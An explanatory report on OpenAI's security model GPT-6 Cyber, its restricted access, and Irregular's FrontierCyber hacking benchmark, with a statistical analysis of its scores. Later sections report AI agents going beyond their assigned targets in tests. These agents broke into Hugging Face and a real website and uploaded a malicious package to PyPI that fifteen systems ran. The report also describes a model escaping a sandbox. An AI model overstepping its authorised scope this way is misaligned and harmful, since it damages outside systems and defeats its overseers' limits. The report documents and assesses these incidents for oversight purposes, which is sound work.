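# How GPT-6 Cyber compares with other AI models in outside tests of hacking and defence

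## What is GPT-6 Cyber, and who is able to test it?

GPT-6 Cyber is an artificial intelligence model for computer security. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, released it on 5 November 2026 to a small group of vetted customers. Like other large language models, it reads and writes text and program code. When a user gives it a target and some tools, it can also run commands, read the results and choose its next step. OpenAI's release announcement, *GPT‑6 Cyber*, describes a model for finding software flaws that an attacker could exploit, confirming them and developing fixes, within limits that a human researcher sets.

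OpenAI built GPT-6 Cyber from GPT-6 Astra, the general-purpose flagship it had released two months earlier. *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber* (Riley, 2026) describes it as a version of Astra trained specifically for authorised vulnerability research, and as OpenAI's fourth security model in a year, after GPT-5.4 Cyber, GPT-5.5 Cyber and GPT-5.6 Cyber. According to *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm* (Shao, 2026), the extra training for these models is meant to make them better at security work and less likely to refuse requests that could help an attacker as well as a defender.

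The second aim is important for interpreting test scores. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that, in OpenAI's testing, GPT-5.6 Cyber responded to 95% of requests for advanced security work, while the general-purpose GPT-5.6 Sol responded to 1.5%. These percentages reflect what each model is allowed to answer, not how good the answers were or what GPT-5.6 Sol could have done without its restrictions.

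OpenAI also trained GPT-6 Cyber to keep to its assigned targets in response to an accident in July 2026, when AI agents in the company's test environments broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, while pursuing a task. Riley reports that in OpenAI's own test of this behaviour, GPT-6 Cyber went beyond its assigned targets in 0.07% of runs, compared with 5.51% for GPT-5.6 Cyber.

### Who may use it

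OpenAI runs its security products under the name Daybreak, which has two tiers of access for vetted users. Daybreak Blue is for defensive work such as reviewing code, analysing malicious software and investigating break-ins. Daybreak Red is for offensive work that a system's owner has authorised, including exploit development and simulated attacks. Only Red customers can get GPT-6 Cyber, and at first only some of them. On release day, OpenAI said it would expand access to all Red customers "over the coming weeks", Shao reported.

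That had not happened by the end of the month. On the Daybreak help page, as it stood on 30 November, OpenAI still required a separate approval for GPT-6 Cyber on top of Red approval, and told customers that switching on Daybreak Red did not supply it. More organisations may have passed that extra check in the meantime, but the rule was the same as in the first weeks. The older GPT-5.6 Cyber, by contrast, was open to every organisation in the tier. The page sets out the position model by model:

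| Model | Ordinary user | Daybreak Blue | Daybreak Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Standard safeguards | Reduced refusals | Reduced refusals |
| GPT-6 Astra | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards, except in organisations that also hold Red approval | Reduced refusals |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (successor to GPT-6 Astra) | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards | Reduced refusals |
| GPT-5.6 Cyber | No access | No access | Reduced refusals |
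| GPT-6 Cyber | No access | No access | Reduced refusals, with separate approval |

According to OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding*, an organisation that wants access to the Red tier must fill in a form. A verification firm called Persona checks the business, and OpenAI then makes its own checks of eligibility and suitability. Buying a contract does not guarantee access. Individuals can apply for the Blue tier but not for Red. Requests to GPT-6 Cyber through OpenAI's programming interface must by default come from network addresses that the customer has registered in advance. Customers may use Daybreak only for internal security work, on systems that they own or have explicit permission to test, and may not pass it on to clients.

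The likely users are large security and technology firms. The Hacker News (2026) listed Accenture, Akamai, Cisco, Cloudflare, CrowdStrike, Fortinet, IBM, Palo Alto Networks, PwC and Sophos among the partners that received GPT-5.6 Cyber in August.

### Flaws, exploits and the tests for them

A hotel can illustrate the terms used in security testing. The owner hires a locksmith to find out whether a thief could get in. The locksmith notices a worn latch on a side door. This is a vulnerability, a flaw that an intruder could use, whether or not anyone ever does. In software, it might be a missing check on who is asking for a file. The locksmith then finds that lifting the handle while leaning on the frame opens the door every time. This method is an exploit. In software, an exploit is a set of inputs, or a short program, that reliably gains something forbidden, such as the contents of the file.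 Security researchers call a flaw a zero-day if the people responsible for fixing it don't know about it, and so have had zero days to repair it.

When an AI model is tested, the software around it is called the harness. The harness gives the model tools and memory, and limits how long it can work. The same model can score higher with better tools and more time, so a difference between two scores can come from the harness rather than the model.

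A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks, the same for every model, with a written rule for when a task counts as solved. A cyber range is a simulated network in which the model must carry out a whole attack, starting from outside and getting past several barriers to reach a target. Safeguards are the refusals, filters and monitoring that control how people use a model.

Tests of hacking ability measure at least four different jobs, and a model can be good at one and mediocre at another.

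Finding a flaw is hard because there is a lot of code to search and much of what looks vulnerable turns out to be safe. Proving that someone can exploit the flaw removes that doubt, but it takes a different skill. ExploitGym, a benchmark that often appears in comparisons of these models, tests only this second skill. As OpenAI explained when it announced GPT-5.6 Cyber, the model gets a known vulnerability and must turn it into a working exploit that runs code of the attacker's choosing. A high score is therefore no evidence that the model could have found the flaw unaided.

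Attacking a whole network requires planning, because one weakness rarely gets an intruder all the way to the target. The intruder has to look around, choose what to try next, remember what failed and carry on. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, Irregular, a security company that AI laboratories hire to test their models, measures this skill, orchestration, separately from vulnerability and exploitation.

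Repairing software flaws is the defender's job. A fix has to close the flaw and leave the program working, and a test has to check both.

Launch figures can mix these jobs together. OpenAI said researchers used GPT-6 Cyber to find 81 previously unknown high-severity flaws in the Firefox browser and to develop working exploits for 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, the core software of many servers. These numbers can't be compared directly, because the first counts flaws found and the second counts exploits built.

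### What the Critical rating means

OpenAI rates GPT-6 Cyber "Critical" for cybersecurity, the top level in its Preparedness Framework. Fortune (2026) describes the framework, which OpenAI first published in December 2023, as an internal policy that bases the company's precautions on the risks a model presents.

OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (August 2026) describes two ways a model can reach Critical. The first is to find zero-day flaws of every severity in many hardened, real-world critical systems and develop working exploits for them, without human intervention. The second is to devise a new strategy for attacking hardened targets and carry out the attack from beginning to end, given only a broad goal. A hardened system is one that its owners have deliberately strengthened against attack.

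OpenAI assigns the rating itself. According to its August statement on GPT-6 Astra, which was then unreleased, several days of internal evaluations and expert assessments led the company to conclude on the evening of 6 August that it could not "rule out" Critical capability. It announced this the next day. It also paused internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security rules, and began monitoring the model's reasoning for risky actions. When Astra came out in September, it was the first model OpenAI had designated Critical, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). GPT-5.6 Cyber, released between the August announcement and Astra's release, had reached only "High".

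The rating means that OpenAI could not rule out the capability, which is a sensible reason for precautions but much weaker evidence than seeing a model demonstrate it. OpenAI later described GPT-6 Astra as having met the threshold, but Riley noted that neither Astra nor GPT-6 Cyber got past the fully hardened targets in OpenAI's own set of challenges. Those challenges may be harder than many real systems, so the failure doesn't refute the rating, but it does cast some doubt on it, because the rating's definition depends on hardened targets. Astra and GPT-6 Cyber also have the same rating, so it doesn't show which is the better hacker.

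### Who is in a position to test it

Four kinds of tester produce the evidence about models like this one, and the ones with the freest hand have the least access.

OpenAI can run tests that nobody else can, because it has the model itself, versions with different safeguards, and as much computing power as it wants to use. It also chooses which tests to run and which results to publish, and it has a product to sell. Its finding that GPT-6 Cyber beats Astra on most security tasks should be read with that in mind.

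A contractor engaged by the maker brings its own tests and staff. Irregular says it "worked with OpenAI" to evaluate GPT-6 Astra, and OpenAI names Irregular in the system card for GPT-6 Cyber, the document that describes the model's tests and risks. Irregular found GPT-6 Cyber and Astra broadly comparable, apart from stronger results for GPT-6 Cyber on long multistep tasks, so the arrangement doesn't force flattering conclusions. But the contractor has only the access that the maker grants, and it has a business interest in being engaged again.

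Government institutes, such as Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), which tests advanced AI models, have less of a commercial stake. They too need the developer's cooperation to test a restricted model, and what they learn does not always reach the public. In August OpenAI promised to work with government agencies and selected AI safety organisations on testing Astra. At the September launch Greg Brockman, one of OpenAI's founders, said the company had done its "standard testing process" with the government, but he declined to elaborate when Fortune asked what the process was.

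Researchers with no connection to OpenAI, such as a university group or a hobbyist with a benchmark, can publish whatever they find, but they cannot apply for GPT-6 Cyber as individuals. A university group would have to qualify as an organisation. A security firm with the right approvals could presumably run a benchmark on its own machines, since the Red tier covers controlled vulnerability research. This seems to be the closest to an independent test that the current rules allow, although the firm would still be a customer whose access OpenAI controls.

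Even approved testers may struggle to measure the model's abilities accurately. Daybreak is off by default, so a tester who forgets to enable it on a general model such as Astra will face the standard safeguards. OpenAI warns new customers that some higher-risk requests may still draw a refusal with everything switched on. A benchmark that scores a refusal as a failure would then understate what the model can do. After the Hugging Face break-in, testers also shouldn't run an agent this strong outside a well-isolated environment, and OpenAI has said that it will recommend security controls to its outside testing partners.

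A researcher with no ties to OpenAI can readily test GPT-6 Astra through an ordinary account, but a low score could reflect the model's safeguards more than its skill. OpenAI says that Astra resists attempts to talk it out of its safeguards much better than GPT-5.6 Sol did, and that the company can tighten the model's refusals for users flagged as potentially high risk. A researcher who sends hundreds of attack requests may well look like such a user. A high score would offer some evidence about GPT-6 Cyber, which derives from Astra, but OpenAI's further training could have changed GPT-6 Cyber in ways that only a direct test would detect.

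Rival companies similarly restrict access to their strongest security models. Google gave vetted defenders the first access to its Gemini 4 Argon in September, Riley reports, and a week later Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, reorganised its verification programme into three tiers. An outsider would need permission from each company to compare all of these systems under one harness and with comparable safeguards.

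## Which outside test put GPT-6 Cyber level with Astra, and which Astra was it?

Irregular tested GPT-6 Cyber on its FrontierCyber benchmark, where it scored about level with GPT-6 Astra, the September flagship from which OpenAI built GPT-6 Cyber. GPT-6 Cyber solved 90 of 288 challenges and GPT-6 Astra solved 96, a gap too small to show that either model is better at hacking. Implicator, an AI news site, reported the scores on 5 November 2026, the day GPT-6 Cyber came out.

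In each challenge, the model gets a real system, such as a phone or a database, and a fixed goal, such as reading a protected file. The testers don't add flaws to the system or suggest how to reach the goal.

The scores of 90 and 96, and their attribution to FrontierCyber, come only from Implicator, not directly from Irregular's results or OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Cyber. Riley, writing on the same day, supports the finding that the two models were broadly comparable, but gives no scores and doesn't name the test.

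### Which model was "Astra"?

OpenAI has named at least three models Astra. Its *Safety overview* (2026) introduced the first, GPT-6 Astra, on 3 September. OpenAI planned to follow it with GPT-6.1 Astra, but Reuters reported on 28 September that the company had shelved that model after internal safety tests. GPT-6.2 Astra came out on 17 November, twelve days after Implicator's article.

This left GPT-6 Astra as the only Astra available on 5 November, and Implicator named it as OpenAI's flagship. That day, Riley used "Astra" alone for the model OpenAI had launched in September. OpenAI had also published its safety results for another model, GPT-6.1 Terra, on 26 October in its *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which is a weaker sign that GPT-6 Astra was still its main point of reference that autumn.

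The Astra in Irregular's test was probably GPT-6 Astra, not GPT-6.2 Astra. Implicator reported a score for GPT-6 Astra, and OpenAI treats GPT-6.2 Astra as a separate model with its own access rules. The British government's testers also treated them as two models in AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). The release dates don't rule out GPT-6.2 Astra. Irregular's results came out on the day OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, so Irregular must have tested that model before customers had it. Irregular could also have had early access to GPT-6.2 Astra, which was less than two weeks from release.

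Irregular's result therefore applies only to GPT-6 Astra. If GPT-6.2 Astra is better at hacking, GPT-6 Cyber could be behind it. Irregular also tested GPT-6 Cyber early, so it may have used a slightly different build from the one customers received.

### What else did Irregular find?

According to Implicator, GPT-6 Cyber had a higher success rate than GPT-6 Astra on long tasks with many steps. Neither model succeeded against a fully hardened target or solved any of the 15 hardest challenges.

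The advantage on long tasks may come from a different test. Irregular has a separate suite called CyScenarioBench, in which a model must carry an attack through many stages and recover when a step fails, and a set of shorter exercises called Atomic Challenges. It ran both, along with FrontierCyber, on GPT-6 Astra. Irregular's earlier *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* used the same three suites, so Irregular probably ran them on GPT-6 Cyber too.

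CyScenarioBench is the most likely source, because it is designed to measure long attacks. This is only an inference, since some FrontierCyber challenges are also long. Irregular's *FrontierCyber* describes one kind that starts with a text message to a phone and ends with access that survives a restart.

How much the advantage means depends on where it comes from. On CyScenarioBench, Irregular had already found that GPT-6 Astra averaged a 59% success rate and solved nine of the ten scenarios at least once. If the suite was unchanged, GPT-6 Cyber could have solved those nine much more reliably, but there was only one scenario that Astra had never solved. With only ten scenarios, going from never solving one to always solving it also raises a model's average by ten percentage points.

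If the advantage came from FrontierCyber's long tasks instead, GPT-6 Cyber must have trailed Astra by more than six on the other challenges, because its total was six lower. OpenAI's extra training would then have helped with the long tasks, while GPT-6 Cyber fell behind on the rest.

The 15 hardest challenges are probably the ones Irregular labels Elite, the top of its four bands of predicted difficulty. Irregular had previously reported that GPT-6 Astra solved no Elite challenge. But failing all 15 doesn't prove that a model has no chance of success, because a model with an 18% chance of solving each challenge would still fail all of them about one time in twenty.

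Implicator includes the failure against hardened targets among Irregular's findings, while Riley places it in OpenAI's own set of challenges. Both could be right. After its own earlier tests of GPT-6 Astra, Irregular wrote that the abilities it saw "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets".

### Were the conditions fair to both models?

For each challenge, Irregular fixes the goal, starting access, tools, and time or text budget. If it did so here, a better harness can't explain the gap.

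Differences in safeguards could matter more, because OpenAI lets GPT-6 Cyber answer requests that Astra would normally refuse. But if Astra refused any of Irregular's challenges, its score of 96 understates its skill, and correcting for those refusals would not put GPT-6 Cyber ahead.

Comparisons with older scores are less reliable. In Irregular's earlier assessment, GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of 226 FrontierCyber challenges (38%), and in the later one it solved 96 of 288 (33%). The lower score doesn't mean that Astra got worse, because Irregular changes the challenges over time and vendors patch the software in them. Irregular therefore compares models only on the same version of the test, run at the same time. Comparing GPT-6 Cyber's 31% with Astra's older 38% would suggest a gap of nearly seven points, more than three times the gap on the shared set.

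### How much do six challenges mean?

GPT-6 Cyber solved 31.3% of the challenges and GPT-6 Astra solved 33.3%. The gap is 2.1 percentage points before rounding.

Chance accounts for some of any gap like this. A model may solve a challenge on one run and miss it on the next, and a different set of 288 challenges would have produced somewhat different totals. The standard error is a measure of how much the gap would typically vary for such reasons. If the two scores came from independent samples, it would be:

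√(0.3125 × 0.6875 / 288 + 0.3333 × 0.6667 / 288) ≈ 0.039

The six-challenge gap is 3.9 percentage points, or about half of one standard error. Researchers usually call a difference statistically significant when it is at least about two standard errors, which here would be roughly 22 challenges. If the models were equally good, a gap of six or more challenges in either direction would still occur more than half the time.

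This calculation doesn't use the fact that both models faced the same challenges. Only the challenges that one model solved and the other failed help show which is better. If the models are equally good, then for each of those challenges, GPT-6 Cyber and Astra are equally likely to be the one that solved it. Statisticians call this comparison McNemar's test.

Astra must have won six more of these tosses than GPT-6 Cyber, because its total is six higher. The two totals don't reveal how many tosses there were, but it is possible to work out what different numbers would mean:

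| Solved only by GPT-6 Cyber | Solved only by GPT-6 Astra | Chance of a split at least this uneven if the models are equal |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 3% |
| 1 | 7 | 7% |
| 2 | 8 | 11% |
| 5 | 11 | 21% |
| 10 | 16 | 33% |
| 20 | 26 | 46% |

The gap is significant at the usual 5% level only if GPT-6 Cyber solved no challenge that Astra missed. One such challenge would raise the p-value to 7%.

There is very likely at least one such challenge, because OpenAI trained the two models differently, and even a single model would probably solve a slightly different set of challenges on a second run by luck alone. If GPT-6 Cyber's advantage on long tasks came from FrontierCyber, it must have solved at least one long challenge that Astra didn't, which rules out the first row of the table. A list of the challenges each model solved would settle the question.

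### Why doesn't this prove that the models are equal?

A bathroom scale accurate to the nearest kilogram may give the same reading for two people whose weights differ by half a kilogram. Matching readings show that any difference is probably small, but they don't prove that the two people weigh the same.

The same applies to FrontierCyber. If the scores are treated as independent samples, the 95% confidence interval (the usual range of plausible values for the true gap) runs from GPT-6 Cyber being 9.7 points behind to 5.6 points ahead. Either model could therefore have a modest advantage, or they could be tied.

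To show that the models are equal for practical purposes, a tester would have to decide how large a difference matters, then show that all plausible gaps are smaller than that. If the limit were five points, this result would not meet it, because either model could plausibly be ahead by more than five.

Using the shared challenges would probably narrow the range. If, for example, GPT-6 Cyber alone solved 10 challenges and Astra alone solved 16, the range for GPT-6 Cyber would run from about 5.5 points behind Astra to 1.4 points ahead. That would still slightly exceed a five-point limit, but it would leave little room for GPT-6 Cyber to be the better model on this test.

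Two models with similar totals can also have different skills, as one might do better on phones and the other on databases. The totals leave out partial progress, such as finding a real flaw without reaching the goal. Irregular records that progress separately.

The scores are much harder to reconcile with a large overall advantage for GPT-6 Cyber on FrontierCyber. The test can detect large differences. On the earlier version, Irregular found that GPT-6 Astra solved 86 challenges and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34, a gap of 23 percentage points and more than five standard errors. If GPT-6 Cyber led Astra by as much as Astra led GPT-5.6 Sol, it would have solved about 160 of the 288 challenges instead of 90.

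## How does the FrontierCyber test work, and how far can it be trusted?

Irregular built FrontierCyber because the strongest models were solving most of the tasks in older tests, so their scores no longer separated them. Many of those tasks also used flaws with public write-ups, so a model could succeed partly from memory. Having models hunt for new flaws in live software prevents them from relying on memory, but the results depend on the software the tester picks, the timing, the tools and luck. As a compromise, FrontierCyber uses real software and challenges whose solutions nobody knows beforehand, but gives every model the same starting position and goal in each challenge.

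### The parts of a challenge

Irregular calls the three parts of a challenge the environment, the objective and the configuration.

The environment is the system under attack. It may be a physical phone in a rack of devices, a database such as PostgreSQL, or an image library inside a service that accepts uploaded files. Irregular keeps the system's normal defences where the set-up allows, and resets it so that each run begins from the same state. Even one extra app or running service can open a new route of attack.

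The objective is the result the model must achieve, such as running its own code on a server or reading the messages on a phone. It is the same for every model.

The configuration is the model's starting position and budget. In one phone challenge, the model controls an ordinary app with no special permissions and must copy a file out of the Downloads folder. In another, it can only send the phone a text message.

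To prove it has solved a challenge, the model must recover a hidden value, called a flag, that appears only when the model reaches the goal. The flag might be in a protected file or a database record. A solved challenge is hard to dispute because a persuasive but false report of a break-in won't contain the flag.

Irregular doesn't plant flaws in the FrontierCyber challenges, so it can't know that every challenge has a solution. Some of the unsolved ones may be beyond any attacker, human or machine, at the time of the test. The highest achievable score may therefore be below 100%, which would put a score of 31% closer to the maximum than it appears.

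Some challenges use an old version of a program with a flaw that is already public, and the model has to work out how to exploit it. Irregular marks these separately because they measure a different skill from finding new flaws. In at least one browser challenge, Irregular switched off the content sandbox, a barrier that confines a web page's code. GPT-6 Astra found a new flaw there and ran its own code inside the browser, but in an ordinary browser an attacker would have needed a second flaw to get past the sandbox.

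### One challenge from start to finish

One of Irregular's published cases, from its assessment of GPT-5.6 Sol, involved a sandboxed runtime, which is software that runs programs in a closed-off area where they can't touch the rest of the computer. Irregular gave the model access to that area and told it to run code outside it.

The model began by reading the runtime's public source code. The developers had added a repair 55 minutes before the test started, and the model identified it as a possible fix for a security flaw still present in the installed version. It used that lead to develop an exploit, escaped and found the flag a little over four hours into the test. Users received the repair in the runtime's next release, four days later.

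The model captured the flag, so the challenge counts as one success in the total, the same as if the model had discovered the flaw entirely by itself. But how it got the flag matters when judging what it did. The developers already knew about the flaw it used, so this was not a zero-day in the usual sense, although almost nobody running the software had the fix. Irregular calls it an "ε-day", after the mathematical symbol for a very small quantity.

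### Scoring before and after the run

Irregular doesn't plant the flaws in its challenges, so it has to estimate how hard they are to find. Before any model runs, it predicts each challenge's difficulty from factors such as the programming language, how closely security researchers have already examined the code, how often flaws have turned up in it, what access the model starts with and how many steps an attack would probably need. For a phone, the estimate starts from the most similar software, such as a browser if the attack begins with a link. Irregular then adjusts the estimate for the attack's entry point, its goal and the device's settings.

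These predictions place each challenge in one of four bands: Easy, Medium, Hard or Elite. Irregular reported these success rates when it ran GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol on the same 226 challenges:

| Predicted band | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

The success rates did not fall from each difficulty band to the next, as they would have if the predictions were good. Both models did better on Hard challenges than on Medium ones, and GPT-5.6 Sol did slightly better on Hard than on Easy. Chance could explain differences of a few points, but the Easy, Medium and Hard labels were almost no help in predicting what GPT-5.6 Sol could solve. They worked better for Astra, which was clearly strongest on Easy challenges. The Elite challenges were clearly harder than the rest, but Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts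 Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports that this version of the test had only seven of them.

Irregular accepts that its prediction for a single challenge can be wrong, so it adds a second scoring pass after the run. Automatic checks confirm whether the model recovered the flag, and experts then examine the route it took and judge what skills it demonstrated. An AI system helps to read the records, using criteria that Irregular has checked against the experts' grades, but its assessment can't replace the flag as proof of a full solution. The rates in the table use the bands predicted beforehand, so they don't reflect the experts' later findings.

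The second pass also gives credit for partial progress, such as a working exploit that gets the model only part of the way to its goal. Irregular leaves markers in the system to detect this. For example, a phone's browser has no legitimate way to learn which other apps are on the phone, so Irregular installs an app with a distinctive name. If that name appears in the model's reasoning, the model has probably extracted information from a part of the phone it shouldn't be able to access. That suggests a previously unknown flaw, even if the model never reaches the file or message it was looking for.

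### What does a solved count hide?

Irregular defines a model's capability as the highest level of difficulty it can reach. The number of challenges solved doesn't measure this, because it counts Easy and Hard successes equally. If two models each solved 90 challenges, the one that solved more Hard ones would be the more worrying attacker.

If the band rates are shares of challenges solved, more than half of Astra's successes in its earlier result must have been on Medium or Hard challenges. No more than about 65 of the 226 challenges can have been Easy, because a larger number would push Astra's total above the 86 that Irregular reported. The same check isn't possible for the later version's totals, 90 for GPT-6 Cyber and 96 for Astra, without rates for each band.

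One flaw might let a model solve several challenges, because the challenges combine different systems with different goals and the same phone or database can appear more than once. The number of challenges solved therefore doesn't show how many flaws a model found. If models tend to solve or fail related challenges together, the test also provides less information than 288 unrelated challenges would, and the gap between GPT-6 Cyber and Astra is more uncertain than a calculation that treats the challenges as unrelated would suggest.

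The number of attempts can make an even larger difference. Suppose a model has a 20% chance of solving a challenge each time it tries. If it gets one attempt, it will solve about one such challenge in five. With five attempts and credit for any success, it will solve about two in three:

1 − 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.67

On CyScenarioBench, Irregular's separate suite of long attacks, for example, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 7 of 11 scenarios (64%) at least once, but succeeded in only 28% of attempts on average. The 64% figure is closer to what a patient attacker could achieve by trying repeatedly, while 28% is closer to what a user could expect from a single run.

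For FrontierCyber, Irregular reported GPT-5.6 Sol's "best-harness" rate, meaning the rate with whichever harness worked best. This is a reasonable way to measure what a model can do at its strongest, but the score depends partly on how many harnesses Irregular tried. Irregular's assessments of GPT-5.6 Sol and Astra also don't give the number of attempts or the budget for each FrontierCyber challenge.

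The total number of challenges solved also leaves out cost, though a model that solves the same challenges for much less money would be more useful to both attackers and defenders. Irregular found that Astra's successful runs were substantially cheaper than GPT-5.6 Sol's, assuming the same price per unit of text.

### Snapshots

At any given time, Irregular uses one version of FrontierCyber, which it calls a snapshot. Each snapshot fixes the list of challenges, the software versions, the goals, the starting positions, the checks for success and the scoring rules. Some challenges use the newest version of a program, and others use a fixed older one.

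Irregular also requires compared models to run at the same time, because the snapshot keeps the software the same while public knowledge of its flaws can grow. Once someone publishes a flaw, a model can read about it instead of having to discover it. Irregular gives the example of one model tested in June and another in September on the same snapshot. It says the scores can't be compared, because the challenges may have become easier over the summer.

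The sandbox case shows how quickly this can happen. A model tested a day earlier would have had to find a flaw unaided, with no repair to read. The repaired flaw would have been gone for a model tested a week later on the newest release. If Irregular had kept the old version, the later model would have had an extra week of public information about the flaw.

Irregular's testing speeds up these changes. When a model finds a new flaw, Irregular reports it to the software's maintainers. Once they fix it, challenges that use the newest version become harder because later models can no longer exploit that flaw.

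### Where does the 9.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol come from?

In Irregular's assessment of GPT-5.6 Sol, the model solved 19 of 197 FrontierCyber challenges, or 9.6%. Comparing that score with GPT-6 Cyber's 31% would suggest that GPT-6 Cyber is more than three times as successful as the older model.

But GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34 of 226 challenges, or 15%, when Irregular ran it again beside GPT-6 Astra. Its score rose by more than half, though the named model was the same.

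The extra challenges alone probably don't explain the rise. If the set of 226 was the old 197 plus 29 new challenges, and GPT-5.6 Sol had repeated its 19 earlier successes, it would have needed to solve 15 of the new ones, or 52%. It solved only 14% even of the challenges labelled Easy. More likely, some of the old challenges had become easier, Irregular had replaced many of them, or the run conditions had changed.

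The other results don't suggest that the set-up was more generous overall, though that is possible. On the Atomic Challenges, Irregular's suite of short exercises, GPT-5.6 Sol's average success rate fell slightly between the two assessments, from 98% to 94% on network attacks, from 91% to 85% on finding and exploiting flaws, and from 56% to 51% on avoiding detection. These drops also show that a model's score can move by several points between assessments even on a suite that, unlike FrontierCyber, doesn't follow changes in real software.

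Astra's 38% was about four times GPT-5.6 Sol's original 9.6%, but only two and a half times what GPT-5.6 Sol scored on the same snapshot, so using the original score as the baseline would have exaggerated Astra's progress. The comparison between GPT-6 Cyber and GPT-5.6 Sol could be wrong by a similar amount or more, since the set had grown again, to 288 challenges. To measure GPT-6 Cyber's lead, Irregular would have to run both models on that set at the same time.

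### Did GPT-6 Cyber and Astra run on the same snapshot?

Irregular had already tested GPT-6 Astra on 226 challenges, so Astra's score out of 288 means that Irregular ran at least part of the test again. It probably did so to compare Astra fairly with GPT-6 Cyber, as it had done when it tested GPT-5.6 Sol a second time beside Astra.

A shared total of 288 doesn't prove that both models were tested on the same software versions or on the same days. Irregular's rule requires both, and the company is unlikely to have broken it in its most prominent comparison of the autumn. If there was a delay, Astra probably went first because it was the older model. GPT-6 Cyber would then have had more public information to draw on, but it might also have faced more patched software. Where the versions stayed the same, the delay would have helped GPT-6 Cyber, making its failure to beat Astra a little more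 significant.

### What the test leaves out

Outsiders can't rerun FrontierCyber because Irregular keeps the challenges private. It has good reason to, since published solutions would soon end up in the text that companies use to train new models. Some of the flaws may also still be open in phones and databases that people use. But the secrecy prevents outsiders from checking whether a goal was sensible, whether a flag could have leaked or whether the mix of challenges favours one model. Irregular has promised a fuller report on the challenges, the scoring, the results and the reporting of flaws. Vendors could also help confirm the findings, since a vendor that issues a fix effectively agrees that the flaw was real. For now, readers can't match most of these fixes to Irregular's results, because Irregular describes the findings only in general terms.

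FrontierCyber also has no active defenders by default, so the systems have security protections but nobody is watching for a break-in. Irregular lists active defence as a possible extension, in which a model would have to reach its goal without setting off alarms or leaving traces in certain logs. An attacker on a company's network usually has to worry about both.

There is some evidence that the lack of active defenders matters. Irregular's Atomic Challenges include a group on evasion, which means avoiding detection by security and monitoring tools. Astra solved two and a half times as many FrontierCyber challenges as GPT-5.6 Sol, but the two were almost equal on evasion, succeeding in 52% and 51% of attempts respectively. A version of FrontierCyber with active defenders might therefore produce lower scores and smaller differences between models.

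FrontierCyber also does not measure repair, since a model gets the flag only by breaking in. OpenAI offers GPT-6 Cyber for both breaking into software and repairing it, so a tie with Astra on FrontierCyber does not show which is better for a company that wants to fix its own software.

### Is Irregular independent?

Irregular is separate from OpenAI but works closely with the companies whose models it tests. Irregular's *The Next Generation of Cyber Evaluations* describes the company as a trusted partner of OpenAI and Anthropic, which use its tests and research to assess their own models. *A Frontier Fortnight*, also by Irregular, uses the phrase "trusted partner" about a period in which Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic each released a major model. In its assessment of Astra, Irregular thanked OpenAI for its "commitment to testing and security" but did not state the terms of the work,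 such as who paid for it or whether OpenAI could ask for changes before publication.

Besides wanting to keep OpenAI's business, Irregular has a reason to show that AI models are dangerous and that existing tests are too easy, because it sells harder tests. This second incentive could make every model look more alarming, but it wouldn't obviously favour either GPT-6 Cyber or Astra.

If the laboratories that build the models can use Irregular's tests themselves, they may see challenges that are hidden from the public. A developer with repeated access could tune a model towards the test, even without meaning to. Irregular hasn't reported this problem with FrontierCyber, and software that keeps changing would be harder to tune for than a fixed set of puzzles.

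Irregular's goodwill towards a developer can affect a score only to a limited extent. The company can choose the challenges and conditions, but once a run begins, the model either recovers a hidden value, called the flag, or fails. Irregular also works with several rival developers and would lose their trust if it favoured one.

Irregular's published findings aren't always flattering either. It judged GPT-5.6 Sol only slightly stronger than the previous model, GPT-5.5, at a similar or slightly higher cost for each success. It added that GPT-5.5 had already found the most serious flaws that GPT-5.6 Sol found. Irregular also doesn't always need a developer's help. For *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, it ran a copy of that model on equipment it controlled and used FrontierCyber as one of three test suites. It can't do the same with GPT-6 Cyber, because OpenAI keeps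 that model on its own systems.

The evidence suggests that Irregular is a real outside check on OpenAI's results, but a weaker one than a tester with its own funding, guaranteed access and a published method would be.

### The 2026 incidents

Irregular's reliability came into question in the summer of 2026, when models it was testing attacked real systems outside the tests. Martin (2026), in *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*, reported that the models came from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta.

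OpenAI (2026) described its case on 4 August. Irregular had told OpenAI's models to find hidden information in a simulated environment and said they had no internet access, but a set-up mistake had given them access. In one test, the target's invented name matched a real web address. The model attacked the real website, apparently through a basic security weakness, and then found and used login details for it. Irregular told OpenAI on 29 July, paused the tests and began an audit. At the time of OpenAI's statement, Irregular had found no effects beyond the site's own data.

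Anthropic disclosed three incidents, which it blamed on a "misunderstanding" with Irregular that left its models connected to the internet. According to Martin, the models broke into real organisations through openings such as weak passwords. In one case, a model built a malicious software package and uploaded it to the Python Package Index, a public library that programmers use to share code, and fifteen real systems ran it. Meta then confirmed that Irregular was also involved in an incident with one of Meta's models.

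Irregular replied that the cases at the three companies came from "the exact same evaluation-environment issue" and that there were "no current open issues". It stressed that no model had broken out of a sandbox or carried out a sophisticated attack, and said it was preparing a white paper on running such tests safely. It would not say whether other clients had been affected, because its investigation was continuing. Martin noted that Irregular's description of the attacks as unsophisticated fits poorly with Anthropic's account, in which one model went to "extensive lengths" to attack the package library.

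Irregular has a point about the cause, since a model that uses an opening left by mistake hasn't shown that it can break through defences. But Irregular was responsible for preventing such openings. The same fault affected tests for at least three clients, which suggests that Irregular's checks missed it more than once. Irregular has refused to say whether other clients were affected, making it harder for outsiders to judge how many results are in doubt.

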